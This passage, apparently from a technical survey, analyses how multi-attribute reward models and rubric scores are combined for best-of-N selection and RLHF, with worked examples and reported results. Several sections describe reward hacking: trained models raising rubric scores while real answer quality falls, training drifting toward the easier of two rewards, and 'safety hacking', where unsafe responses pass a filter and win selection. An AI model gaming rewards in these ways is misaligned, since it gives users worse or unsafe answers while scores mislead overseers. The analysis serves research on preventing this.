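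They built it in three stages:

1. They took an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 ratings from its internal representation. The ratings came from eight datasets.
2. They corrected each attribute score for verbosity.
3. They trained a small gating network to read the prompt and output 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. It learned from pairwise choices in ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

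The correction was necessary because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that they all share. With v for the verbosity score, each attribute score R_i becomes

R_i − λ_i·v

The constant λ_i makes the rank correlation between the corrected score and verbosity zero on a reference dataset. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A response with helpfulness 3.5 and verbosity 3 drops to 2.6, while one with helpfulness 3.2 and verbosity 1 drops only to 2.9 and now ranks higher.

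Zero correlation across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee zero correlation among the candidates for one prompt, especially among the few with the highest scores. The correction also removes any real tendency for longer answers to be better.

ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so ArmoRM scores all N candidates in a BoN batch with the same fixed weights. If a harmless question gets an unsafe answer, the gate can't raise the weight on safety for that answer.

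ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for the 340B HelpSteer2 model. Its gains over the Bradley–Terry model came on difficult chat pairs (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM's training also used more data than the Bradley–Terry model's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

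### The move back to a single score

NVIDIA's next reward models dropped the weighted sum. In the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on helpfulness alone is easier to train and use, because the objectives can't conflict and there is nothing to combine. Their best model started from that helpfulness model and then learned from pairwise choices. Annotators had also recorded how much better the preferred response was, on a scale m from 1 to 3, and the team multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by this number:

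loss = −m · log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The model scored 93.7 on RewardBench. A further adjustment to its network weights raised the score to 94.1, the highest among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. Training on the same choices without the helpfulness stage gave 92.7, so ratings and choices seem to contain partly different information.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the single output and the scaled loss. It also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. This training worked only when it started from a model already trained to reason. NVIDIA's *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page now lists the hosted version of the five-attribute model as deprecated.

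Researchers still study ArmoRM. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used it as one of two test cases for a tool that examines the internals of reward models. In a single-score model, the score rises along one fixed direction in the internal representation. ArmoRM has no such direction because the weights on its attributes change with the prompt, so the tool defaults to the mean of the 19 attribute directions.

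Huo and colleagues, however, take the uneven results of their attribute tests as a reason to pursue multi-objective training. One way to do that is to use several attributes in training but still select by a single preference score.

### One backbone with two heads

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with SMORM, short for "joint single and multi-objective reward model". A language model (the backbone) converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers (the features). Two linear layers (the heads) both use these features. The preference head outputs one preference score, and the attribute head outputs a score for each attribute.

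Both heads and the backbone train together on the sum of two losses, the Bradley–Terry loss on pairwise choices and the regression loss on rated responses. The two datasets needn't contain the same prompts, which helps because pairwise choices are much easier to collect than careful ratings of five attributes.

The trained model can rank candidates in three ways:

- SMORM-F uses only the preference head.
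- SMORM-L uses the mean of the attribute scores.
- SMORM-M averages the scores from both heads.

All three need only one pass through the backbone, whereas averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models needs two.

### The best-of-N experiment

Zhang and colleagues used Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, as the base model. They took 1,000 held-out prompts from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise preferences, and varied N from 1 to 405. The gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

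The test had two settings. In one, the reward models were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback choices, the same kind of data as the test prompts. In the other, they were trained on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset. The attribute ratings came from HelpSteer2 in both. The first Skywork test used only rated responses that were also in the preference data, so any benefit had to come from the ratings rather than from extra text.

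The comparison included two earlier remedies. GRM trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it, and ODIN trains separate heads for quality and length. These are the results for reward models built on Gemma-2B:

| Selector | Gold score, same data source | Gold score, different data source |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | fell as N grew | higher than the separately trained average |
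| GRM | rose slowly, then flattened | fell as N grew |
| ODIN | not reported | rose modestly |
| Average of separately trained models | not reported | rose steadily, but stayed below the preference model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | kept rising | highest of all |

SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M in both settings. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the table can't show how large the gaps were.

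Neither the preference model nor GRM clearly over-optimised when built on the larger Mistral 7B and trained on Skywork80K, but SMORM still had higher gold scores. With a stronger backbone, joint training may therefore matter less for avoiding a drop in gold scores but still improve the selected responses.

The two settings differ in the amount of data as well as its source. Skywork80K has about four times as many comparisons as the Unified-Feedback sample, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. This may be why the plain preference model did relatively well in the setting that was meant to be harder.

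### Why the separate average lost

Averaging the scores of the separately trained models did worse than using the preference model alone, but this is weak evidence against combining attributes in general because the attribute model was poor. In a related test with the same backbone and HelpSteer2 ratings, a mean of attribute scores ranked only 55.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Averaging a useful score with one that weak is likely to make it worse.

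If the average also weighted the attributes equally, it rewarded verbosity. An attribute model with the HelpSteer2 weights, or with ArmoRM's correction, might have done better.

Zhang and colleagues don't report best-of-N results for two of the most relevant selectors, SMORM-L and the separately trained attribute model used alone. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a mean of attributes saturates earlier or later than a preference score, or whether joint training prevents an attribute mean from over-optimising.

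The close match between SMORM-F and SMORM-M may also be due to a difference in scale. If the preference scores vary much more across candidates than the attribute means do, they dominate the average, and both selectors nearly always pick the same candidate. Ruling this out would require standardising both scores before averaging them.

### How far the gold scores can be trusted

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model labelled the proxies' training data. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their gold model and first group of proxies on Unified-Feedback choices, so these models may share any biases in those choices. For the proxies trained on Skywork80K, a falling gold score could mean that selection exploited an error, or that the two datasets reflect preferences for different kinds of answer.

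A comparison judged by GPT-4o offers some support. The team trained Gemma by reinforcement learning against SMORM-F and against the plain preference model, then had GPT-4o compare the two versions' answers to 500 prompts. With the smaller training set, GPT-4o chose the SMORM-F version 75.7% of the time and the other version 23.8%. However, its instructions listed "level of detail" among the criteria, which could favour longer answers. The team did not check the best-of-N winners this way.

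The curves also stop at N = 405, far below the largest N used by Coste and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. A defect in the top 0.01% of scores would affect only 4% of selections at that N, so the finding that the curves kept rising applies only to moderate N.

### Joint training on benchmarks

Benchmark tests do include the attribute mean. The following table shows RewardBench accuracy for each head, trained separately and jointly. The runs with 40,000 choices took their ratings from HelpSteer2, and those with 400,000 took theirs from UltraFeedback, a larger dataset rated by GPT-4.

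| Backbone and number of choices | Preference, separate | Preference, joint (SMORM-F) | Attribute mean, separate | Attribute mean, joint (SMORM-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training improved both heads in every row. The preference head remained clearly better than the attribute mean with Gemma, but the attribute mean was slightly ahead with Mistral, so neither is the better selector in general, even in pairwise comparisons.

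The largest improvement, from 66.0 to 79.9, came almost entirely from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 71.8 to 94.4, and safety, where it rose from 54.3 to 83.6. Accuracy in the benchmark's other two categories, difficult chat and reasoning, rose by less than two points each. HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute, so the attribute head probably learned to score safety from the preference data. If so, SMORM-L is partly a preference score.

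The weights mattered too. Zhang and colleagues trained a gating network like ArmoRM's on a Mistral model, using the same 40,000 choices and HelpSteer2 ratings. The gated model scored 89.0, about nine points above the plain mean, and accuracy on difficult chat rose from 61.8 to 80.5. A plain mean can therefore make an attribute model look much weaker than it is. The gated model also slightly outscored the 70B HelpSteer2 model, which scored 88.8, although the larger model hadn't been trained on the 40,000 choices.

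### The verbosity and complexity scores

An appendix to the paper uses RM-Bench, another set of paired responses, to examine why attribute models fall short. The better response is more detailed in the easy pairs, more concise in the hard pairs, and the same style as the other response in the normal pairs.

The 340B HelpSteer2 model scored 81.0% on easy pairs and 56.1% on hard ones. A leading single-score model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% and 46.6%. A penalty on verbosity would produce this difference, since it lowers accuracy when the longer answer is better and raises it when the longer answer is worse.

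Zhang and colleagues then looked at the normal pairs, in which the two responses should have nearly the same complexity and verbosity scores. For each attribute, they subtracted the worse response's score from the better one's.

| Attribute | Separate training: mean (variance) | Joint training: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) |
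| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) |

After separate training, the complexity score varied more than the helpfulness score, even though style was supposed to be constant. That variation adds noise to a plain mean of the scores. Joint training reduced the variance of the complexity score by more than 90% and of the verbosity score by 85%.

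Zhang and colleagues stress this drop in style noise, but the change in correctness may matter more. Before joint training, the correctness score did not favour the better response on average, and adjusting the style weights could not have fixed that.

The jointly trained verbosity score moves in the opposite direction to length, unless the table reverses the scale. The mean difference is −0.30 on easy pairs, where the better response is more detailed, and +0.33 on hard pairs, where the better response is more concise. The score seems to have become partly a measure of something other than length. A developer who gave it a negative weight, as in the HelpSteer2 models, could end up rewarding long answers.

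A second appendix tracks all five attribute scores during reinforcement learning. Training against the plain preference model raised the scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against SMORM-F raised all five. These scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares a backbone with the preference head that guided the training. If the backbone overrates some kind of response, both heads may overrate it, so the rise in all five scores is not independent evidence of better answers.

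### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues explain the success of SMORM-F with a theorem. Under their assumptions, there are constants c and ε such that, for every response,

attribute mean ≥ c × preference score − ε

Both heads are linear functions of the same features, so the proof splits the average attribute head into a part proportional to the preference head and a remainder. The first part contributes c times the preference score. Because the features are bounded, the remainder changes the average attribute score by at most ε in either direction.

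The inequality sets a floor on the attribute mean, and a higher preference score raises that floor when c is positive. It doesn't show that the attribute mean itself is higher. Suppose c = 0.5 and ε = 1:

| Response | Preference score | Floor for attribute mean | Actual attribute mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

Both responses satisfy the theorem, yet A has the higher preference score and the lower attribute mean. The same proof also gives an upper bound on the attribute mean of c × preference score + ε. A higher preference score therefore guarantees a higher attribute mean only if the preference scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 4 in this example. This guarantee is least likely to apply in BoN, which chooses among top candidates whose scores are often close together.

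Its assumptions also allow c to be zero, which makes the floor −ε for every response. Some floor of this form exists for any two linear heads on the same bounded features if ε is large enough. The result is informative only if ε is small compared with the spread of the scores, and the paper doesn't estimate ε.

Even a tight bound would apply only to the model's predicted attribute scores, which can be wrong. The proof also takes the features as given, so it would hold equally for two heads fitted to a frozen backbone and doesn't explain why joint training helps.

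A second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives each head a lower mean squared error than separate training. The argument is that ratings and choices both carry information about the shared backbone, so using both allows a more precise estimate.

Suppose one measurement of a quantity has error variance 1, and a second, independent one has error variance 4. The best weighted average puts 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and its error variance is 0.8, lower than that of either measurement alone. If the second measurement is also off by a constant b, the mean squared error with the same weights becomes 0.8 + 0.04b². This exceeds 1 once b is greater than about 2.2, so adding the second measurement helps only if its bias is small enough.

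The theorem assumes that this bias is negligible. In practice, the balance between the two losses matters. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the attribute loss from 0.01 to 10. Both heads beat their separately trained versions at the middle weights, but the preference head did slightly worse than its separately trained version at a weight of 10, and the attribute head did slightly worse than its own at 0.01.

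Joint training could also reduce the average error and still leave a rare, badly overrated type of response at the top of the ranking.

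## Combination rules that stop one attribute offsetting another

In the kettle example, the plain mean returned the two-sentence answer because a very high brevity score made up for mediocre correctness. This is usually called compensation. Better weights change how much of one attribute offsets a loss in another, but any sum of the scores still allows it. Under HelpSteer2's goodness score, 1.23 extra points of helpfulness always offset one lost point of correctness, whether correctness falls from 4 to 3 or from 1 to 0.

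Designers of national wellbeing indices face the same problem. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of their methods, sorts aggregation rules into three classes. Sums and arithmetic means are fully compensatory, because gains elsewhere can offset any deficit at a fixed rate. The geometric mean, which the UN uses in its Human Development Index, is partially compensatory, because each further drop in one attribute takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset. The minimum is non-compensatory, because the overall score is always that of the worst attribute.

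The minimum has the drawback that one large negative error can sink a good response, so a partially compensatory rule is a natural compromise.

### Adding log-sigmoid scores

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives such a rule from the Bradley–Terry model. It applies when each attribute has its own reward model, trained on pairwise choices about that attribute alone.

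1. For each attribute, pick a reference response to the prompt. Call a response "good" on that attribute if a judge would prefer it to the reference.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is σ(r_i − ref_i), where r_i is the response's score on attribute i and ref_i is the reference's score.
3. If the judgments on different attributes are independent, the chance that the response is good on all of them is the product of these chances.
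4. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

The result is

S(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + … + log σ(r_K − ref_K)

Subtracting the reference also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores. In a plain sum, the constant doesn't affect which candidate wins, but here it could, because it would shift the candidates along a curve.

The paper's own example has two responses and two attributes.

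| Chance of beating each reference | Scores relative to the references | Raw sum | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 2.20 and 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | −0.20 and 4.60 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums tie, although the second response would lose to the reference more often than not on one attribute. The log-sigmoid sum favours the first response by about 1.8 to 1. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1, that ratio sets how much more probable the first response becomes. Best-of-N selection uses only the order, so the first response wins. Multiplying the chances without taking logarithms would give the same order.

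### How much compensation remains

The slope of log σ equals 1 minus the chance of beating the reference, so a gain on an attribute adds less the better that attribute already is. For the response at 0.45 and 0.99, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small gain on the weak attribute raises the total 55 times as much as the same gain on the strong one. The total also can't exceed its lowest term, because no term can exceed zero. This response therefore stays below log 0.45 = −0.80 however much its second attribute improves, while the balanced response is already at −0.21.

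When scores are far below the reference, log σ(t) is almost equal to t, so the rule is close to a plain sum and a high score on one attribute can again fully offset a low score on another. For example, a response 4 points below the reference on both attributes has the same total as one that is 7 points below on the first and 0.6 below on the second, so a lead of 3.4 points offsets a deficit of 3. This can't happen well above the reference. If one response is 4 points above on both attributes, a response only 1 point above on the first can't match its total, whatever it scores on the second.

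The choice of reference therefore determines how much offsetting the rule permits. A very high reference gives a plain sum, and a very low one ranks responses roughly by their worst attribute. Using a separate reference for each attribute also weights the attributes. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes its term level off at a lower reward, so harmlessness has more influence on which response is selected.

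The ceiling gives some protection at large N. An overestimate on one attribute can raise that attribute's term only to zero, so a rare, very large error there can't make a response that is poor on the others score highest. Underestimates can still lower the combined score without limit, as they can under the minimum, and errors shared by all attributes still affect it.

### The independence assumption

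Step 3 needs its assumption because each reward model gives the probability that a response is judged good on one attribute, not the probability that it is judged good on several at once. The assumption applies to judgments of a single response, so helpful responses may still tend to be less harmless across the base model's output.

If the two attributes are not independent, the chance that a response is good on both can lie anywhere between p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The order of the responses in the paper's example would not change, because the first response's chance would be between 0.80 and 0.90 and the second's between 0.44 and 0.45.

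When two responses score closely, the choice between them depends on the assumption that the attributes are independent. A response at 0.60 and 0.60 gets a product of 0.36 and narrowly loses to one at 0.40 and 0.95, which gets 0.38. Without that assumption, the true chance of satisfying a judge on both attributes could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60 for the first response and from 0.35 to 0.40 for the second. Human raters show a halo effect, so a judge who likes a response on one attribute tends to like it on the other too. That pushes the true chance towards the upper end of each range, which would make the first response the better choice.

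### The best-of-N test

Transforming a single score in this way keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can't change which one best-of-N selects. Any benefit in best-of-N must therefore come from how the rule combines attributes. In reinforcement learning, transforming a single score does matter. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores multiplies the second one's relative probability by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

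Wang and colleagues tested the combination on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small reward model for each attribute on Anthropic's public preference data and drew candidates from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. N ran from 1 to 191, which corresponds to a nominal KL of up to 4.3. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores:

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

The team tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best one, 0.5. The log-sigmoid rule used the base model's estimated median score on each attribute as the reference. A selected response counted as a success only if a larger reward model, not used in the selection, scored it above the base median on both attributes.

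The log-sigmoid sum succeeded more often. The paper calls the improvement significant but shows it only as curves, without giving a number for its size. At N = 191, the raw sum often selected candidates with one score much higher than the other, while the log-sigmoid sum selected candidates whose two scores were closer together. Helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated in the base model's output, so candidates that were good on both would have been rare.

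If anything, the tuning favoured the baseline, which used the weight that scored best on the evaluation metric, while the team did not optimise the references. But the definition of success favoured the new rule, because both use the base median and require a response to do well on each attribute. A user who would trade a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness might prefer the raw sum's choices. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference dataset as the selectors, so the test could miss errors that they share. The only baseline was a weighted sum, so the test does not show whether the much simpler minimum would have done as well.

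A later variant makes the threshold and the penalty explicit settings. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the idea of diminishing returns from economics. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness score r becomes log(r + 1) above zero and 2r below it, while the helpfulness score stays the same. They used the rule only in training. An automatic judge rated the resulting model more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of non-tied comparisons, and more helpful in 52%. The rule still lets helpfulness compensate for harm, but each point of harmlessness lost below zero takes two points of helpfulness to offset instead of one.

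### Rubrics and the weight of each criterion

Most work on this problem in 2026 concerns rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria for judging a response. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the overall score is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. A rubric can contain dozens of criteria, so several trivial successes can offset one serious failure.

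*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares two responses to a question asking for the capital of France. One correctly answers Paris. The other gives the wrong city but adds a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are each worth one point, the wrong answer wins by two to one. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a response can earn three points for one recommendation if three criteria describe it in different words.

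Their remedy keeps the weighted sum but improves the weights. A language model compares the criteria in pairs, in both orders, and picks the more important of each pair. If it picks the same criterion both times, the method records a fixed ratio α between the two weights. It then derives the weights that best fit all the ratios. In the Paris case with α = 3, correctness would get a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each, so the correct answer would win by 0.6 to 0.4. But with ten minor criteria of equal weight, α would have to exceed 10 for correctness to outweigh them combined.

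On six sets of paired responses, these weights raised accuracy over equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on the set that tests precise instruction-following. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each set, which may account for some of the gain. However, every value they tried from 2 upwards beat the strongest rival method on average over four of the sets.

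Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found almost no benefit from more elaborate weighting. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared a weighted sum with a hierarchical version and with weights computed by another published scheme. The weighted sum ranked 73.2% of pairs correctly with one judge and 73.0% with another. The alternatives changed this by −1.7 to +0.3 points. The two results are compatible because the weighted sum already used importance ratings from 1 to 5. Weighting criteria by importance seems to help, but more elaborate schemes seem to add little.

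### How unequal score spread distorts rankings

A judge can also give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no, and then a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this with fixed judges and equal weights. The score for each criterion is the log-probability that the judge answers "yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "no", so a positive score means the judge rates the response as meeting the criterion.

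A criterion's reward gain is its average score among responses that meet it minus its average among those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, the gain averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 2.5 times as much influence on the total as one with the same weight that is one standard deviation below it.

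In the following invented example, response A meets the first two criteria and B meets only the third.

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Mean of raw scores | Mean after clipping to −4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B | −4 | −4 | 15 | 2.3 | −1.3 |

B wins on raw scores because the judge is extremely confident about one criterion. Clipping removes the excess and A wins.

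Fan and colleagues show that the difference in total score between two responses splits exactly into three parts, which come from the number of criteria each response meets, the unequal gains, and the remaining scoring error. Mistral's raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

Giving every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even when the team used the true labels to do it. The share of PointRubric groups that Mistral ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Equalising the gains means dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, which magnifies the error when the gain is small.

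Their own rule, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead:

1. Pool the scores of all candidates for a prompt on all criteria.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, at the point where scores lie closest to their cluster's median.
3. Replace every score below the low median with that median, and every score above the high median with the high one.
4. Average the results for each candidate.

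The rule needs no labels and adapts to each batch. The team compared it with four others: the mean of the raw scores, the number of positive scores (binary), the mean of the judge's "yes" probabilities, and a rule that converts each criterion's scores into wins and losses between candidates and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them.

The next table gives Top-1 accuracy, the share of groups in which the highest-scoring response was actually the best or tied for best. This measure is the closest to best-of-N selection. When several responses tie for the highest score, the group counts as the fraction of them that are actually best. RubricHub-6 is a second dataset, with six responses and 16 criteria per prompt.

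| Rule | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 68.1% | 54.1% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Raw scores | 87.1% | 72.2% | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| "Yes" probabilities | 89.9% | 71.7% | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| Wins and losses | 85.2% | 68.5% | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 90.2% | 73.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |

Dual-Center Clipping came first in all four columns, but often narrowly. With the Mistral judge, its lead over "yes" probabilities on PointRubric is one group out of 417. Binary scores did much worse than the other rules, partly because counting positive scores produces many ties. The gaps shrink with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the best and worst rules on PointRubric differ by only 2.3 points. Replacing Mistral with Qwen helped more than any change of rule. On RubricHub-6, for example, it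 raised the result for raw scores from 72.2% to 91.0%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting high scores. A version that clipped only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups entirely correctly, against 1,007 for the full rule. This is consistent with the log-sigmoid sum, which also limits high scores and leaves low ones almost unchanged, though Fan and colleagues did not test that sum. Their "yes" probability rule adds the probabilities, which estimates how many criteria a response meets, whereas adding their logarithms estimates the chance that it meets all of them.

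The ground truth also defines the best response as the one that meets the most criteria, so meeting a trivial criterion still makes up for missing an essential one. Clipping stops an extreme score from offsetting several ordinary ones, but it would still pick the wrong answer about the capital of France. On a separate test set, where the true ranking gave some criteria three times the weight of others, clipping with equal weights did slightly worse than raw scores when Qwen was the judge (81.0% of groups entirely correct, against 81.6%). The RubricHub-6 labels come from a model's review, and its groups have only six responses. Extreme scores decide more winners at larger N, so clipping might matter more there.

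### Compensation in training

Studies from 2026 have examined one attribute offsetting another in training, not selection. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. The model's score for covering the rubric's criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the rubric's criteria earned credit only if all the criteria in their group were met, the physician score fell less, to 34.9. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), a chat model's total rubric score rose as its conciseness declined. Averaging broader dimensions equally made the final model worse than the ordinary weighted sum did, while standardising each dimension first made it better.

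In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove, in a simplified model of training, that any rule that treats two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone steers training towards the easier reward. In one experiment, they trained a model to give short, correct answers to maths problems. When the two rewards were simply added, at least one of four attempts was correct on 22% of problems, compared with 58% when brevity earned credit only if the answer was correct.

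A selector can still pick short, wrong answers over correct ones when no candidate is both correct and short, even though it can't make the base model drift towards short answers. Suppose 5% of responses are correct and long, 50% are short and wrong, and none is both correct and short. If the selector scores correctness and brevity as met or not met and weights them equally, these two groups tie, and a random choice among their responses is correct only 9% of the time.

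## Using one attribute as a pass mark

The pass-mark rule from the kettle example discards candidates that score below a threshold on one attribute, usually safety, and ranks the rest by another, such as helpfulness. A high score on the second attribute therefore can't make up for failing the first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls this constrained best-of-N. The threshold works better on a safety classifier's probability than on a Bradley–Terry score, whose level can shift between prompts.

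If each draw passes with probability q, the probability that none of the N candidates passes is (1 − q)^N. With q = 40%, this probability is 60% for one draw and 0.6% for ten. When none passes, the selector can abstain (as in Wachi and colleagues' method), give a standard refusal, draw more candidates or return the one with the best safety score, though this last option gives up the guarantee.

More samples help less than the formula suggests, because the pass rate q varies between prompts. In one test on harmful requests, the selector abstained 14.2% of the time at N = 1 and still 1.3% at N = 256. If every prompt had the same pass rate, four samples would have cut abstentions to 0.04%. The abstentions that remain at N = 256 come from prompts where almost no samples pass.

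### The case for "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning they pursue one main goal and require only that the others reach an acceptable level. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models. In its experiment, a 7-billion-parameter chat model generated 20 responses per prompt, a reward model scored their harmlessness on a range from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which ones were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% above −12. On this view, selecting for harmlessness scores much higher than −12 gains little, and selection should focus on helpfulness instead.

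Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, gave a stronger reason to stop at a threshold. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, using one score for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. When they maximised either score alone, a separate quality measure rose and then fell. They called the score at which quality peaked a proxy point. The best pair of values for the two scores together differed from the two separate proxy points, so one can't set each threshold in isolation. They therefore trained the model to reach the best pair of values without exceeding them.

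A pass mark in best-of-N applies only half of this remedy. It sets a minimum safety score but no maximum helpfulness score, so selection still raises the helpfulness score as far as N allows.

The method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, called SITAlign, isn't best-of-N either. It steers the model one token at a time:

1. Sample ten candidates for the next token.
2. For each, generate a continuation and score it on every attribute, to estimate the final scores.
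3. Compute a weight for each secondary attribute, which is zero if the attribute is already expected to meet its threshold.
4. Raise the probability of tokens with a high weighted sum, and draw the next token.

The thresholds therefore apply to expected scores, and an individual response can still miss them.

The main comparison was with MOD, a decoding method that uses a weighted sum of the attributes. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model. On a safety dataset, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. SITAlign also met its 50% target for harmlessness, though MOD did better on that attribute. The two methods made different trade-offs, and MOD with a smaller weight on harmlessness might have closed the gap in helpfulness. The paper does not settle whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation.

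Their 90% figure also means that up to one in ten responses above the threshold was harmful, and a selector that ranks the passing responses by helpfulness might favour the harmful ones.

### Safety hacking

Wachi and colleagues call this failure safety hacking, when the selected response passes the learned safety filter but violates the true safety criterion. For this to happen, the filter must wrongly pass an unsafe response, and the reward model must then wrongly rank it above every safe candidate that passed. Abstaining doesn't count as safety hacking.

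For a reward score t, let A be the chance that a single draw passes the filter, is safe and scores above t. Let B be the same chance for an unsafe draw. For any choice of t,

chance of safety hacking ≥ (1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one unsafe passing response scores above t and no safe one does. In that case the winner must be unsafe. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe gives a case in which the winner must be safe, and so an upper bound:

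chance of safety hacking ≤ 1 − (1 − B)^N + (1 − A − B)^N

The asymptotic result follows from the lower bound. Suppose we can raise t as N grows so that the expected number of safe passing responses above it, N·A, shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N·B, grows without limit. Then the chance of safety hacking tends to 1. Under this condition, the unsafe responses have the heavier reward tail, and the result holds however rare they are.

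The condition can hold even when the reward model's errors are normally distributed. It holds if true reward is bounded and, among responses that pass the filter, the errors have a larger standard deviation on unsafe responses than on safe ones. This is the earlier problem of larger errors on bad responses, limited to those that pass.

Safety hacking can occur even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. In the paper's simplest case, the base model has only two outputs. Both pass the filter, and the unsafe one has probability ε and a slightly higher reward score. The selector returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a thousand, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of safety hacking. The average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero with ε, but a smaller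 ε only raises the N at which safety hacking becomes likely.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of passing candidates are unsafe, and they make up half of the top 1% of reward scores. The other half of the unsafe candidates are spread evenly over the lower 99%, where they are about 0.5% of the total. Let N count only candidates that pass. The winner comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^N, so

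chance of an unsafe winner = 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^N) + 0.00505 × 0.99^N

The middle column below is for the case where safe and unsafe candidates are evenly mixed throughout the top 1%. In the last column, unsafe candidates still make up half of the top 1% but all of the top 0.1%.

| N | Evenly mixed top 1% | Only unsafe candidates in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
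| 100 | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | over 99.9% |

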